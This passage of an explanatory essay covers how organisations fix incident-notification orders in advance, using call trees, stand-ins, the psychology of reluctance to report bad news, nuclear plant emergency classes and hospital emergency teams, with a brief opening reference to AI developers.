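# Notification orders fixed before a crisis, in organisations and in AI development

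## What a notification order is

A notification order is a rule, written before any crisis, that sets who must be told about an incident, in what order, by when and by whom. Governments, universities and dam owners include such rules in their emergency plans, usually under another name, such as notification flowchart, call tree or contact matrix. Companies that train advanced AI models face the same design problem, because a model's misbehaviour can harm people who cannot learn about it unless the company tells them.

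The Victorian Government's *Cyber Security Incident Management Plan* (2025), which covers departments and agencies in the Australian state of Victoria, contains a typical order. An agency that confirms an intrusion into its systems first places the incident on a six-level scale, from an "event" with no impact to an "emergency" that may involve deaths. It must notify the state's Cyber Incident Response Service within 72 hours if the incident is "limited", or within 12 hours if it is "major" or "critical". It does this through an online portal or, outside business hours, by telephone with a written follow-up through the portal. The state's Department of Government Services then confirms the category, which determines whom else the agency must notify. The possible recipients include the agency's parent department, its insurer, the state's information commissioner, ministers and the Premier.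 Technical staff analyse and contain the breach while the notices go out, and the agency should not notify anyone beyond the list.

### The parts of an order

The trigger is the event or finding that starts the notifications. Victoria's is a confirmed compromise, graded by severity, but a plain list also works. *Emergency Notification To University Administration* (Hallman, 2012) lists fifteen triggers for the campus police at the University of Wisconsin–Platteville, including a power outage, a missing person and a high-speed pursuit. The fifteenth is "any other situation an employee believes warrants notification", so a junior officer doesn't have to find an unusual case on the list before reporting it.

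Each step after the trigger is a position in the order, together with the person or body who must be told at that point. In its *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tells dam owners to put names, positions, telephone numbers and radio call numbers on the chart itself, and to review the whole plan at least once a year.

Steps need deadlines, but a short deadline gives staff less time to make a report accurate. One solution is a staged report, in which staff send a short notice early and fuller reports as they establish the facts. Under the Government of Canada's plan for cyber security events, a department files an initial report within one hour of detecting an incident and a detailed one within 24 hours.

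The channel is the means of delivery, and an order can also settle who may use it. Utah Valley University's *Campus Crisis Communications Guidelines & Protocols* (2026) assigns each channel to particular roles. The police, the emergency manager and two communications officials may send a mass text, while dispatchers run the public address system. The choice of channel also affects whether the sender can know that a message was received and read. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that the sender of an email cannot be sure that anyone has received it, let alone read it.

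A stand-in is a named person who is notified, and may act, when the first person can't be reached. Oregon State University's *Crisis Communication Contact Matrix* names several people for most roles, to be contacted in the order listed. Utah Valley University ranks nine officials who can make decisions in an emergency, so the president has eight stand-ins.

A bypass route is a permitted way to skip someone in the notification order who is implicated, absent or unwilling to pass the message on. At Utah Valley University, the police may warn students and staff of a threat to life without anyone's approval and before telling the vice president in charge, so an absent or hesitant vice president cannot delay the warning.

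Planners forget the default action more easily than any other part. This is what happens if nobody decides within a set time. In an invented example, the duty officer closes the laboratory if the director has not decided within thirty minutes whether to close it.

Government guidance on contact plans mostly covers basic but important practical details. The UK Government Communication Service's *Crisis Communications Planning Guide* (2024) advises press teams to hold both email addresses and telephone numbers, prepare alternative contacts for absences and nights, and name a first, second and third in command. The US government's *Crisis Communications Plan* advises businesses to keep paper copies of their contact lists at a second site and to write down which situations justify waking a manager at night.

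### Notice, escalation, sign-off and disclosure

Plans often run these four together under the word "notify". They differ in what the recipient has to do.

Someone who gives notice informs the recipient and does not wait for a reply. At Loyola University Chicago, for example, the director of campus safety must make sure the president's office hears immediately about every emergency, however small, but is not asking the president for anything.

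Escalation means passing an incident to someone with more authority or wider duties. *The Amber Book*, the UK Cabinet Office's crisis manual for central government, describes how the department leading on an emergency can escalate it to the Cabinet Office. Officials there assess it and advise the Prime Minister's Office, which decides whether to activate COBR, the committee that runs the national response.

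Sign-off is approval that must be given before the next step can happen. For a local flood or a rail accident, the Government Communication Service puts the lead department's communications director in charge of public messages, with sign-off from the Prime Minister's Office.

Public disclosure means telling everyone, as Utah Valley University does when it puts a banner across the top of its website. It differs from notifying an affected party, which is an outside person or organisation harmed or endangered by the incident. NIST advises agencies to notify outside organisations whose connected systems could be harmed without a warning, and an agency can do that privately, well before any press release.

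Notices, escalations and sign-offs differ in what happens if the recipient never answers. A notice has still served its purpose. An escalation leaves a decision unmade, though the people below can usually carry on with what they were doing. A missing sign-off blocks every step that depends on it. So a plan that requires someone to "notify and consult" the general counsel may contain a sign-off that its drafters didn't intend.

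### Chain, tree and broadcast

In a chain, each person tells the next. For major emergencies, DePaul University's *Assignment of Functions and Responsibilities* begins with a chain in which the caller rings 911 and then the Public Safety office, which contacts outside agencies and its own director. Chains are slow, and they break if one person can't be reached. The news stays fairly secret because few people know it at any moment and each knows who told them. Six retellings can turn "someone may have copied the files" into "someone copied the files", but each person can also ask questions and catch mistakes before passing the message on.

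In a tree, each person tells several others. The sample call tree in NIST's guide has a coordinator and an alternate at the top, then four team leaders, then the technicians below them. Trees are much faster than chains and involve fewer retellings, because a tree that reaches dozens of people may be only three levels deep. However, different branches can end up with different versions of the story, and the news doesn't stay secret for long because dozens of people know it within minutes.

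A broadcast sends everyone the same message at once. It arrives almost immediately, and no intermediary can garble it. However, an error reaches the whole list because nobody in between can correct it, and any recipient can forward the message to a journalist. Recipients may also each assume that somebody else on the list is dealing with the problem. Utah Valley University reduces the risk of error by approving message templates in advance for cases such as a campus closure or an active threat.

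Real notification orders tend to mix chains and broadcasts. Hallman's policy starts with a chain, in which the officer on duty tells a supervisor or the safety director. That person then broadcasts the news in one group text to seven senior officials, from the chancellor to the head of athletics. I expect most of the benefit comes from having one experienced person hear the facts, and be able to question them, before the seven officials read them.

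### An illustration in numbers

The inputs below are invented, and serve only to show how the shapes behave.

In a chain of six people, each call might take five minutes and succeed with probability 0.9. If every call succeeds, the message reaches the end after 6 × 5 = 30 minutes. The probability of that is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the chain fails almost half the time.

If every step also has a stand-in who is just as easy to reach, a step fails only when both people are out of reach. That has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the whole chain completes with probability 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. If a caller gives up on the first person after five minutes, the extra calls add only about three minutes on average.

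That result assumes the two failures are independent, and often they are not. The person and the stand-in may work in the same building, use the same mobile network, sit in the same meeting or take the same public holiday. The incident itself can also cause both failures, as when a cyber attack takes down the email system and cuts off both people, and perhaps the contact list as well. A stand-in in another city, on another network, is therefore more useful than one at the next desk. NIST warns planners that a disruption may make some staff unavailable, and suggests training an alternate team from another region. If the stand-in is out of reach with probability 0.5, instead of 0.1, whenever the first person is, each step works with probability 0.95 and the chain completes with probability 0.95⁶, about 0.74. If the two always fail together, the stand-in adds nothing and the figure drops back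 to 0.53.

Suppose each person in the tree calls three others, and each call takes two minutes. Three is realistic, since FEMA usually recommends that one person contact no more than three or four parties. Three levels hold 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 people, and the last person on each level hears after 6, 12 and 18 minutes respectively. A single caller would need 78 minutes to reach them all.

But the tree is fragile near the top. If one person at the first level can't be reached, 12 others miss the message too, the three that person should have called and the nine below them. With the same 0.9 chance of success for every call, someone on the bottom level gets the message with probability 0.9³, about 0.73, and on average only about 30 of the 39 people get it. The lone caller reaches 35 on average. So does a broadcast if each recipient sees it with probability 0.9, because one person's absence doesn't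 stop anyone else from getting the message.

Stand-ins for only the 12 people who have calls to make raise the tree's average to about 36. An even simpler repair is to give the person at the top the whole list. If they notice that a first-level call has failed, they can ring the three stranded people between minutes 6 and 12, and the remaining calls are still finished in 18 minutes. This works only if the failure is visible, which is a reason to count a voicemail as a failed call.

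NIST suggests testing call trees against a time limit, and an organisation could replace the invented 0.9 with a measured figure by running a few of these tests at awkward hours.

### What any order has to settle

Before a notification order takes effect, somebody has to judge whether its trigger has occurred, often on poor information. The Government of Canada tells departments in doubt that it is "better to over report than to under report". The Cabinet Office relies on several routes for information to reach central government, including departments, local responders, a round-the-clock watch team and the news media, so that one person's hesitation does not stop the information from getting there.

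Who is told first depends on what that recipient can do with the news. *Crisis Comms Briefing Plan*, a checklist for a university communications office, puts the public ahead of the university's leaders where lives are at risk. Members of the public can then get to safety. NIST recommends first telling the team that assesses the damage, where possible, since its findings shape everyone else's instructions. Hallman has the officer make the scene safe before telling any supervisor.

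Notification orders also differ in who may stop the news from going further. At Loyola University Chicago, the president's office is always told, but it tells other senior officials only as the incident requires. The Victorian Government leaves some later steps to the discretion of whoever comes before them in the order. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Incident Management Plan* goes further by letting a group inside the agency decide whether and when to tell the unit that runs COBR about an incident. This discretion spares busy people a lot of trivial news, but it also lets one office end the notifications. Organisations fix an order in advance partly to keep that power from people with a reason to delay.

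A recipient's silence can mean that nobody has reached them, or that they have heard but not decided. National Louis University's draft *NLU Critical Incident Preparedness Plan* covers the first case by having the caller move to the next person in order while still trying the original one. An undecided recipient needs a different rule. NIST suggests escalation steps for any recovery action that staff do not complete in the expected time, which at least moves the problem to someone else. If any step in a notification order requires a sign-off, the order also needs a default action, with a time limit and a named person to carry it out. An order made up entirely of notices can do without a default action because nothing waits on a reply.

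## Why organisations fix the order in advance

The case for fixing a notification order before a crisis has four premises:

1. Whoever discovers a crisis must decide what to do under time pressure and with poor information.
2. That person often bears a private cost for raising the alarm.
3. People who write the rule earlier, before anyone knows whom the crisis will embarrass, leave that private cost out.
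4. Staff will follow the rule when the time comes.

If all four conditions hold, a rule set in advance gets the organisation warnings that would otherwise arrive late or never. Psychologists have studied hesitation and the downsides of delivering bad news for more than fifty years, and the evidence for both is fairly good. It is less clear that people set embarrassment aside when they write the rules, or that staff follow the rules afterwards.

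### Witnesses who hesitate

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room with an intercom, supposedly to discuss college life with other students. The other students' voices were recordings. One speaker began to stammer, choke and call for help, as if having an epileptic seizure, and the experimenters timed how long the real student took to come out and report it. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166.

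Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and many asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still undecided about whether to respond when the experiment ended after six minutes. On a checklist afterwards, 26 of 65 students ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening" and 20 ticked that they had suspected a fake. An engineer looking at a strange server log could have the same doubts. Students who hesitated also tended to stay silent, since none who let three minutes pass after the seizure ever reported it.

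Extra witnesses didn't make up for this. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of n witnesses helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each witness's chance of helping. Their figures for the end of the seizure give about 0.85 for one witness, 0.86 for two and 0.84 for five. The four additional people added nothing by then, and in the first minute the victim was considerably less likely to get help with five witnesses than with one. That is a good reason to name one person at each step of a notification order.

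Later research limits this finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. It also cites a study of CCTV footage from three countries in which bystanders intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But people in a street can see both the danger and each other, while colleagues who notice the same odd result on separate screens are more like the students on the intercom, who could not see one another.

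### The price of bringing bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term "MUM effect" for people's reluctance to pass on bad news, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages". They wanted to show that bad news alone was enough to cause this reluctance. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed their experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as the messenger's history with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the news.

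The effect has held up in later experiments. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had people tell a friend or a stranger how they had scored on a fake test. Those reporting a low score waited longer before speaking, whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger. In another of Dibble's experiments, the delay grew steadily as scores fell from high to medium to low. A field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), used postcards left on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. Finders returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

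Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Most earlier studies attributed this reluctance to the messenger's fear of looking bad. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12), and fear of looking bad didn't predict it at all. But the students were only imagining the situation, and in it they had nothing to do with the friend's failure. A manager who reports a fault in their own department has much more reason to fear blame.

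That fear is partly justified. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people see those who deliver bad news they did not cause. In the first, which The Psychologist describes, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether the participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as relatively unlikeable, although the colleague had no influence on the draw. The dislike did not extend to bystanders, so staying silent was safer than delivering the news. It was stronger when the bad news was unexpected and weaker when recipients knew that the messenger meant well.

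Employees may keep a concern to themselves because they fear the consequences of raising it or think doing so is pointless. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, and 34 of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common subject was the performance of a colleague or superior. Of all 40 interviewees, 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damage to working relationships, 25% thought speaking up was pointless and 22.5% feared retaliation. Of the 34, 26 believed that other employees knew of the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the 85% is a poor guide to other workplaces. The interviews also can't show how often the same people did speak up.

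Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* traces widespread silence partly to managers who dislike criticism from below and partly to exaggerated fears among staff. For example, if someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues might conclude that the objection was the reason.

### The manager's calculation

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent with an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each outcome by its probability.

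In a simple example, a warning sign has a 10% chance of being serious, and delay in a serious case does the organisation 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Sending a notice does 5 units of harm through lost staff time and disruption, so the organisation should want it sent. But the manager who would send it also expects 12 units of personal embarrassment, and so compares 10 with 5 + 12 = 17 and waits.

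With the same numbers, the organisation gains from a notice whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 5%, but the manager sends one only when it is above 17%. Warnings between those two levels go unreported. These are the faint early signs, since even an embarrassed manager will report an obvious catastrophe.

The example generously assumes that the manager counts the whole 100 as a personal loss. In practice, much of that loss may fall on customers or on whoever has the job next year. A manager who feels only half of the organisation's costs compares 5 with 2.5 + 12 = 14.5, and will not report anything below a 29% chance.

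Exaggerated fear can change the decision by itself. If the real embarrassment would be 4, a well-informed manager compares 10 with 9 and sends the notice. A rumour about a lost promotion may be enough to raise the manager's estimate from 4 to 12, and the manager then withholds the notice.

People may not weigh the risks of speaking up at all. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* points out that the established remedies for silence assume people deliberately weigh risks, and looks instead at "implicit voice theories", people's unspoken beliefs about when it is safe to speak. Milliken and colleagues themselves add that a frightened person recalls frightening examples. If silence is mostly habit or fear, incentives matter less, and a plain instruction to ring a particular number matters more.

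### Binding a later self

Now suppose that a committee writes the rule a year earlier. Nobody on it knows whether the trouble will start in finance or engineering, so nobody knows who will bear the 12. The committee compares 10 with 5 and writes that the manager must send the notice. The embarrassment is still a real loss to whoever suffers it, but it's a poor reason to leave other people in danger.

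Economists and philosophers call this self-binding, or precommitment. The standard example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Thomas Schelling's essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) opens with this passage from Homer. His later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), describes a person whose preferences about an act change when the time comes to act. The person knows this in advance and would like to make the decision beforehand.

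The philosopher Jon Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) examines the traditional view of self-binding as a calm decision that prevents later ones made in passion. His chapter *Ulysses Revisited* lists passion, changing preferences and inconsistency over time as reasons for self-binding. The means include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, and keeping oneself ignorant of it.

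Elster's formal definition of commitment, as Verbeek (2007) reports it, covers only the removal of options. An agent commits by acting at time 1 to remove some of the options they would otherwise have at time 2. Most notification orders don't meet this definition, because the manager can still stay silent. The order only discourages silence, by making it a breach of a rule instead of a judgement call. A monitoring system that automatically alerts a second office meets the definition.

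In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. A duty officer faces the same problem when the manager who signed the notification order says at midnight to wait until morning. With a clearly written order, the officer knows to follow the earlier instruction.

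Schelling is less sure that a person's earlier decision should override their later one. In the film of *Moby Dick* that he describes, Captain Ahab begs the crew not to cauterise his leg. He understands the stakes as well as they do, and the people who approve of holding him down won't be burned themselves. Similarly, a manager in a crisis may know something that the committee didn't. If the rule only requires a notice, the manager can easily compromise by sending it with their reasons for thinking nothing is wrong. A rule that forces an evacuation or a shutdown allows no such compromise, so it needs a much stronger case.

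A more serious objection to the third premise is that the people who write rules mostly write them for others. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) gave up the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He was influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that the constraints people seek in politics are always meant for somebody else. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and notes that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears. *Ulysses Rebound* lists this "binding-others problem" as one of the two most general objections to treating constitutions as precommitments.

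Executives who write a notification order can't foresee the next incident, but they can guess that notices to a regulator will embarrass them. They may therefore write strict duties for the night shift and leave themselves discretion. Schelling warns of a related danger, that the "wrong self" acts first and uses the binding rule to protect itself.

The objection limits the premise but doesn't refute it. Writing the rule early removes embarrassment that could fall on anyone, such as the manager's 12, but not burdens that predictably fall on one office. That office shouldn't draft the rule alone. Someone who would be harmed if the office stayed silent, such as a customer or an insurer, should see the draft.

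### Getting people to follow the rule

The other general objection in *Ulysses Rebound* is "non-bindingness", meaning that whoever makes a commitment can also drop it. Schelling explains that the law doesn't enforce promises to oneself because a promise needs an addressee, and people who are their own addressee can release themselves whenever they like. Enforcement also needs somebody with an interest in it, as a lender has in collecting a debt, and nobody has that interest when a person vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast.

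Good intentions are not enough on Elster's account of preference. As Verbeek sets it out, an agent prefers x to y if and only if the agent would choose x when offered both. Nobody can then choose against their own preferences, which is why Ulysses has to be tied to the mast. A manager who still compares 10 with 17 will wait, whatever the rule requires.

One response is to penalise silence. The manager will send the notice if the expected penalty is more than 7. If silence is discovered only when the warning proves serious, which happens 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 70, and few organisations would punish a missed phone call that harshly. If auditors find half of all missing notices, a penalty just above 14 is enough, so frequent checks are more practical than severe punishments.

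Reducing the embarrassment from 12 to below 5 would work without any penalty. Routine notices may help, since John and colleagues found that people dislike messengers more when the bad news is unexpected.

Schelling's point about addressees suggests another fix, which is to owe the notice to someone who will complain if it doesn't come, such as a regulator or a business partner. A manager can't release the organisation from a duty it owes to an outsider. Even so, executives have concealed data breaches that the law required them to report, so an outside addressee makes notice more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

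### Plans written for show

An organisation may also write a plan mainly to reassure other people. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the sociologist recalls studying oil-spill plans in Alaska after the Exxon tanker accident of 1989. In the public library in Valdez, where the Alaska pipeline ends, Clarke found a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Government agencies had approved the industry's own plans, although they were so optimistic that Clarke called them "fantasy documents". In one scenario, 4,000 barrels spill. Skimmers collect 1,000 and crews recover another 1,500 from the shore, a recovery rate of 62.5%, and only 100 are left to disperse naturally after the clean-up. Clarke counts 20% as a success, and wrote during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill that no response on open water had ever recovered that much.

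In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke argues that managers use such plans to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes a close parallel to a notification order. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war set out lines of command and who would replace anyone who died. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters. The steps and stand-ins may all have been in place, but no one could explain what purpose they served.

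Guillén complains that Clarke wavers between saying these documents change nothing and saying they make disasters worse. Guillén suspects the second, because people who believe in a plan become less vigilant. But Clarke isn't against planning, and Clarke's book includes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

Notification orders are much easier to test than oil-spill plans. A company won't spill 4,000 barrels of oil to see whether its skimmers work, but it can phone everyone on its list at three in the morning. If nobody can say when the company last made those calls, the order probably exists only for appearances.

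### Crises that nobody foresaw

Planners tend to model new plans on disasters they know. According to Guillén, electrical utilities based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. Clarke says the oil industry's planners applied assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water to huge spills.

A notification order is less prone to this mistake than a clean-up plan because it only settles who hears about a problem, not how to fix it. An open-ended trigger, like the one in Hallman's campus policy for any situation an employee thinks worth reporting, can cover an event nobody imagined. The list of recipients is harder to get right because a new kind of crisis may harm people no planner thought to include, so someone in the order should be responsible for asking who else is in danger.

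Schelling also points out that people may need to escape an earlier commitment in an emergency, and he wants a way out that can't be abused. For notices, a fairly simple one is to let staff add recipients on their own judgement but not drop any.

### False alarms

If 10% of warning signs are serious, nine out of ten notices will concern minor issues. In the example above, sending them is still worthwhile, because a hundred notices cost 500 and save 1,000.

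Notices do less good if recipients grow tired of false alarms. If recipients act on only a fraction f of the notices they receive, each notice saves 10f on average, which exceeds the 5 lost to each notice only when f is above one half. A rule that produces so many notices that people ignore most of them therefore does more harm than good, even if each notice looked justified to its sender.

Raising the trigger would reduce false alarms, but it would also bring back some of the silence the rule is meant to prevent. It is usually better to make each notice less of a burden. If the first notice is two lines to one experienced person, and its burden is 1 instead of 5, it is worth sending at a 1% chance of serious trouble when the recipient always acts on it. At a 10% chance, it is worth sending as long as the recipient acts on more than one notice in ten. By this reasoning, the Canadian government's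 advice to over-report when in doubt makes sense, provided that the initial report is short and the detailed one comes later.

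## What starts the order, and who may start it

Some triggers are measurements, such as a pressure reading or a patient's pulse, and others rest on judgement, such as a nurse's worry or an engineer's sense that something is wrong. Measured triggers are less affected by people's reluctance to pass on bad news, but they detect only what someone thought to measure. People using their judgement can notice almost any problem, but they have to be willing to speak up.

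### Missed crises and false alarms

Raising a measured threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed crises. In an invented example, a monitoring system scores 1,000 incidents, 20 of which are real crises. Harmless incidents score 0 on average and crises score 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so no threshold separates the groups completely. Each missed crisis does 100 units of harm.

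| Threshold | Crises missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Total loss at 5 units per false alarm | Total loss at 1 unit per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 302 | 1,650 | 440 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 155 | 1,090 | 470 |
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 65 | 940 | 680 |
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 22 | 1,110 | 1,020 |

If a false alarm does 5 units of harm, the best of these thresholds is 1.5, which misses almost a third of the crises. If it does 1 unit of harm, the best is 0.5, which misses about one in fifteen. Short first notices reduce the harm from false alarms, so they also justify a lower threshold.

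Letting someone who watches the system start the order on their own judgement, as a second trigger, also helps. If that person catches half of the crises that score below 1.5, the number missed falls from 6.2 to 3.1. That saves about 310 units, so it is worthwhile unless they also raise more than about 60 extra false alarms at 5 units each.

### The four nuclear emergency classes

US nuclear plants have unusually detailed triggers. *Emergency Classification*, from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines four classes of emergency. The industry's trade association wrote a standard set of thresholds for these classes, which plants adapt to their own instruments (NEI, 2012). Many thresholds concern the three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Others use the estimated radiation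 dose to a person outside the plant.

| Class | Barriers | Estimated dose outside the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | No barrier threshold | None, but a release above twice the plant's limit for 60 minutes counts | Operators prepare to respond |
| Alert | Cladding or cooling system lost or at risk | Over 10 millirem | Emergency staff stand ready |
| Site Area Emergency | Any two lost or at risk | Over 100 millirem | Response centres open, and staff needed for a nearby evacuation go to their posts |
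| General Emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or at risk | Over 1,000 millirem | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

The top dose threshold matches the level at which federal guidance calls for protecting the public. The two below it are a tenth and a hundredth of that level, so a plant should send notices well before anyone needs to leave home. Some thresholds are based on time. A plant that loses all mains and backup AC power for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot is in a Site Area Emergency, because long power failures contribute heavily to the risk of core damage.

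NEI also rules out several excuses for delay. When a threshold includes a duration, the plant should declare as soon as the condition seems likely to last that long. If nobody knows when a radioactive release began, staff should assume that it has already lasted long enough. An earthquake still counts if the shaking stops before anyone finishes the assessment. If an operator quickly fixes a problem before the declaration, the plant may no longer need to declare it. This exception is harder to police. NEI limits it to fast-moving situations and warns plants not to delay a declaration in the hope of a repair.

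The Emergency Director declares the emergency. The shift manager holds that role at first, so the control room doesn't have to wake an executive for permission. Directors can also declare on judgement if the situation fits the definition of an emergency class but meets no listed threshold. NEI recommends prompts in the operating procedures because someone under stress may forget to check the thresholds.

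### Why the county hears before the regulator

Appendix E to the federal reactor rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of operators having the relevant readings, and to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Those authorities decide whether to alert the public through a system designed to reach people nearby within about 15 minutes. If each stage takes its full allowance and officials decide at once, the alert reaches residents about 45 minutes after the first clear reading.

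Under 10 CFR 50.72 (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*), a plant must notify the federal regulator, the NRC, immediately after notifying state or local agencies and no later than one hour after declaring the emergency. Separate rules for newer reactor designs, also on CustomsMobile, keep the same order.

State and local officials come first because they can order an evacuation. The NRC explains that plants call them directly because people nearby may need to act at once. Sending the warning through Washington would give those people less time to leave if they have to. Plants also report to the NRC in case it has to intervene or give accurate information to a worried public.

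State and local governments also help to set the triggers. Each plant agrees its first thresholds with them, which the NRC must approve, and reviews the thresholds with them every year. The officials who may be called have therefore had a say in what justifies a call, which probably makes them more patient with a false alarm.

The same federal rule covers events that fall short of an emergency, with deadlines of one, four or eight hours. Plants have four hours to report a safety matter for which they plan a news release, so the NRC is less likely to learn of it from the press. They have eight hours to report sending a radioactively contaminated person to hospital. During any reported event, they must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This trigger is useful in accidents that nobody anticipated, because operators can recognise that they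 are confused before they can identify the fault.

The NRC is considering a shorter list of reportable events. In *Proposed Rule* (2024), NRC staff suggested dropping non-emergency reports that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate other tracking. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that a much wider proposal in September 2026 also included changes to these reports. The cuts could also remove faint early signs of trouble.

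### Three hours at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and the reactor started losing cooling water. Operators misread their instruments and thought the system held too much water. The plant did not declare a site emergency until shortly before 7 a.m., when the core was already badly damaged. It then reached the state's emergency agency within minutes. Its call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office went to an answering service, and the regional staff did not get the news until their office opened at about 7:45.

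Almost all the delay in telling the state came before the declaration. The phone calls were fairly quick, except the one to the regulator. A list of telephone numbers could not have shortened those three hours, because nobody with the power to start the notifications had recognised the emergency.

The NRC rewrote its emergency planning rules in 1980, partly in response to the accident. The new rules included the four classes and the 15-minute limit for notifying state and local governments. But the 15 minutes started at the declaration, and the rules set no time limit for making the declaration. The NRC adopted 15 minutes as a goal for declarations in 1995 and made it a requirement only in 2011.

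The NRC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2011), the US government's official journal. It had found 13 real events between 2000 and 2009 in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all. All were Unusual Events or Alerts, the two lowest emergency classes, and none required measures to protect the public. The NRC worried that the same failure could happen in a worse accident.

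Under the 2011 requirement, plants must have the *capability* to declare an emergency within 15 minutes, so operators may delay a declaration while they do something more urgent for safety. The NRC can accept the delay if state and local authorities still have time to protect people and the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause of the delay.

### Drill scores and real emergencies

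The NRC has indicators for plants' performance in drills and exercises, the share of emergency staff who take part, and emergency facilities and equipment. The performance indicator measures how often staff classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time. Its rating changes from green to white below 90% and to yellow below 70%. For participation, the limits are 80% and 60%.

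Recent overall results are good. For 2025, the NRC placed five reactors in the second of its five performance categories because each had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. It placed none in a lower category. A white emergency indicator would normally move a reactor out of the top category, so no more than those five can have finished the year below the drill standard.

These scores are weaker evidence about real emergencies than they seem. Drill performance was already high in the years when the NRC found its 13 late or missing declarations. The Federal Register explains that the exercises had become predictable. The emergency climbed through the classes in order, the crew was never allowed to stop the accident before a release, and the release came after the General Emergency and ended before the exercise did. Such a drill doesn't test whether a crew can recognise an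 emergency on an ordinary night, because the crew already knows one is coming and only has to decide which class applies. The 2011 rule therefore also required more varied scenarios.

Real declarations are too rare for a detailed check of the scores. In 2020, power reactors declared seven Unusual Events. According to the NRC, two probably wouldn't have needed a declaration under NEI's newer thresholds, which the plants involved had not yet adopted.

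Drills may soon matter even more. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, in which plants show that they can respond instead of following detailed requirements. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) describes a staff recommendation to cut routine inspections at a typical reactor from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, including some inspection of emergency preparedness. If the NRC adopts both changes, it would be wise to include some unannounced drills in which the correct answer is that nothing has happened.

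### Hospital staff who do not call

Hospitals provide much more evidence on real triggers because patients deteriorate every day. Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a small group with intensive care skills that ward staff can call to a patient's bedside. The written criteria for calling the team usually include limits for pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Often, staff may also call because they are worried about a patient, even if no reading is abnormal.

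The largest early test was the MERIT trial in Australia. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that 12 of the trial's 23 hospitals were randomly assigned to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes how the trial began with two months of baseline measurement. Hospitals in the team group then spent four months educating staff and six months running the new system. The main outcome combined unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

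Staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the team and 3.1 in the others, but the trial found no significant difference in the main outcome. One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They had called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

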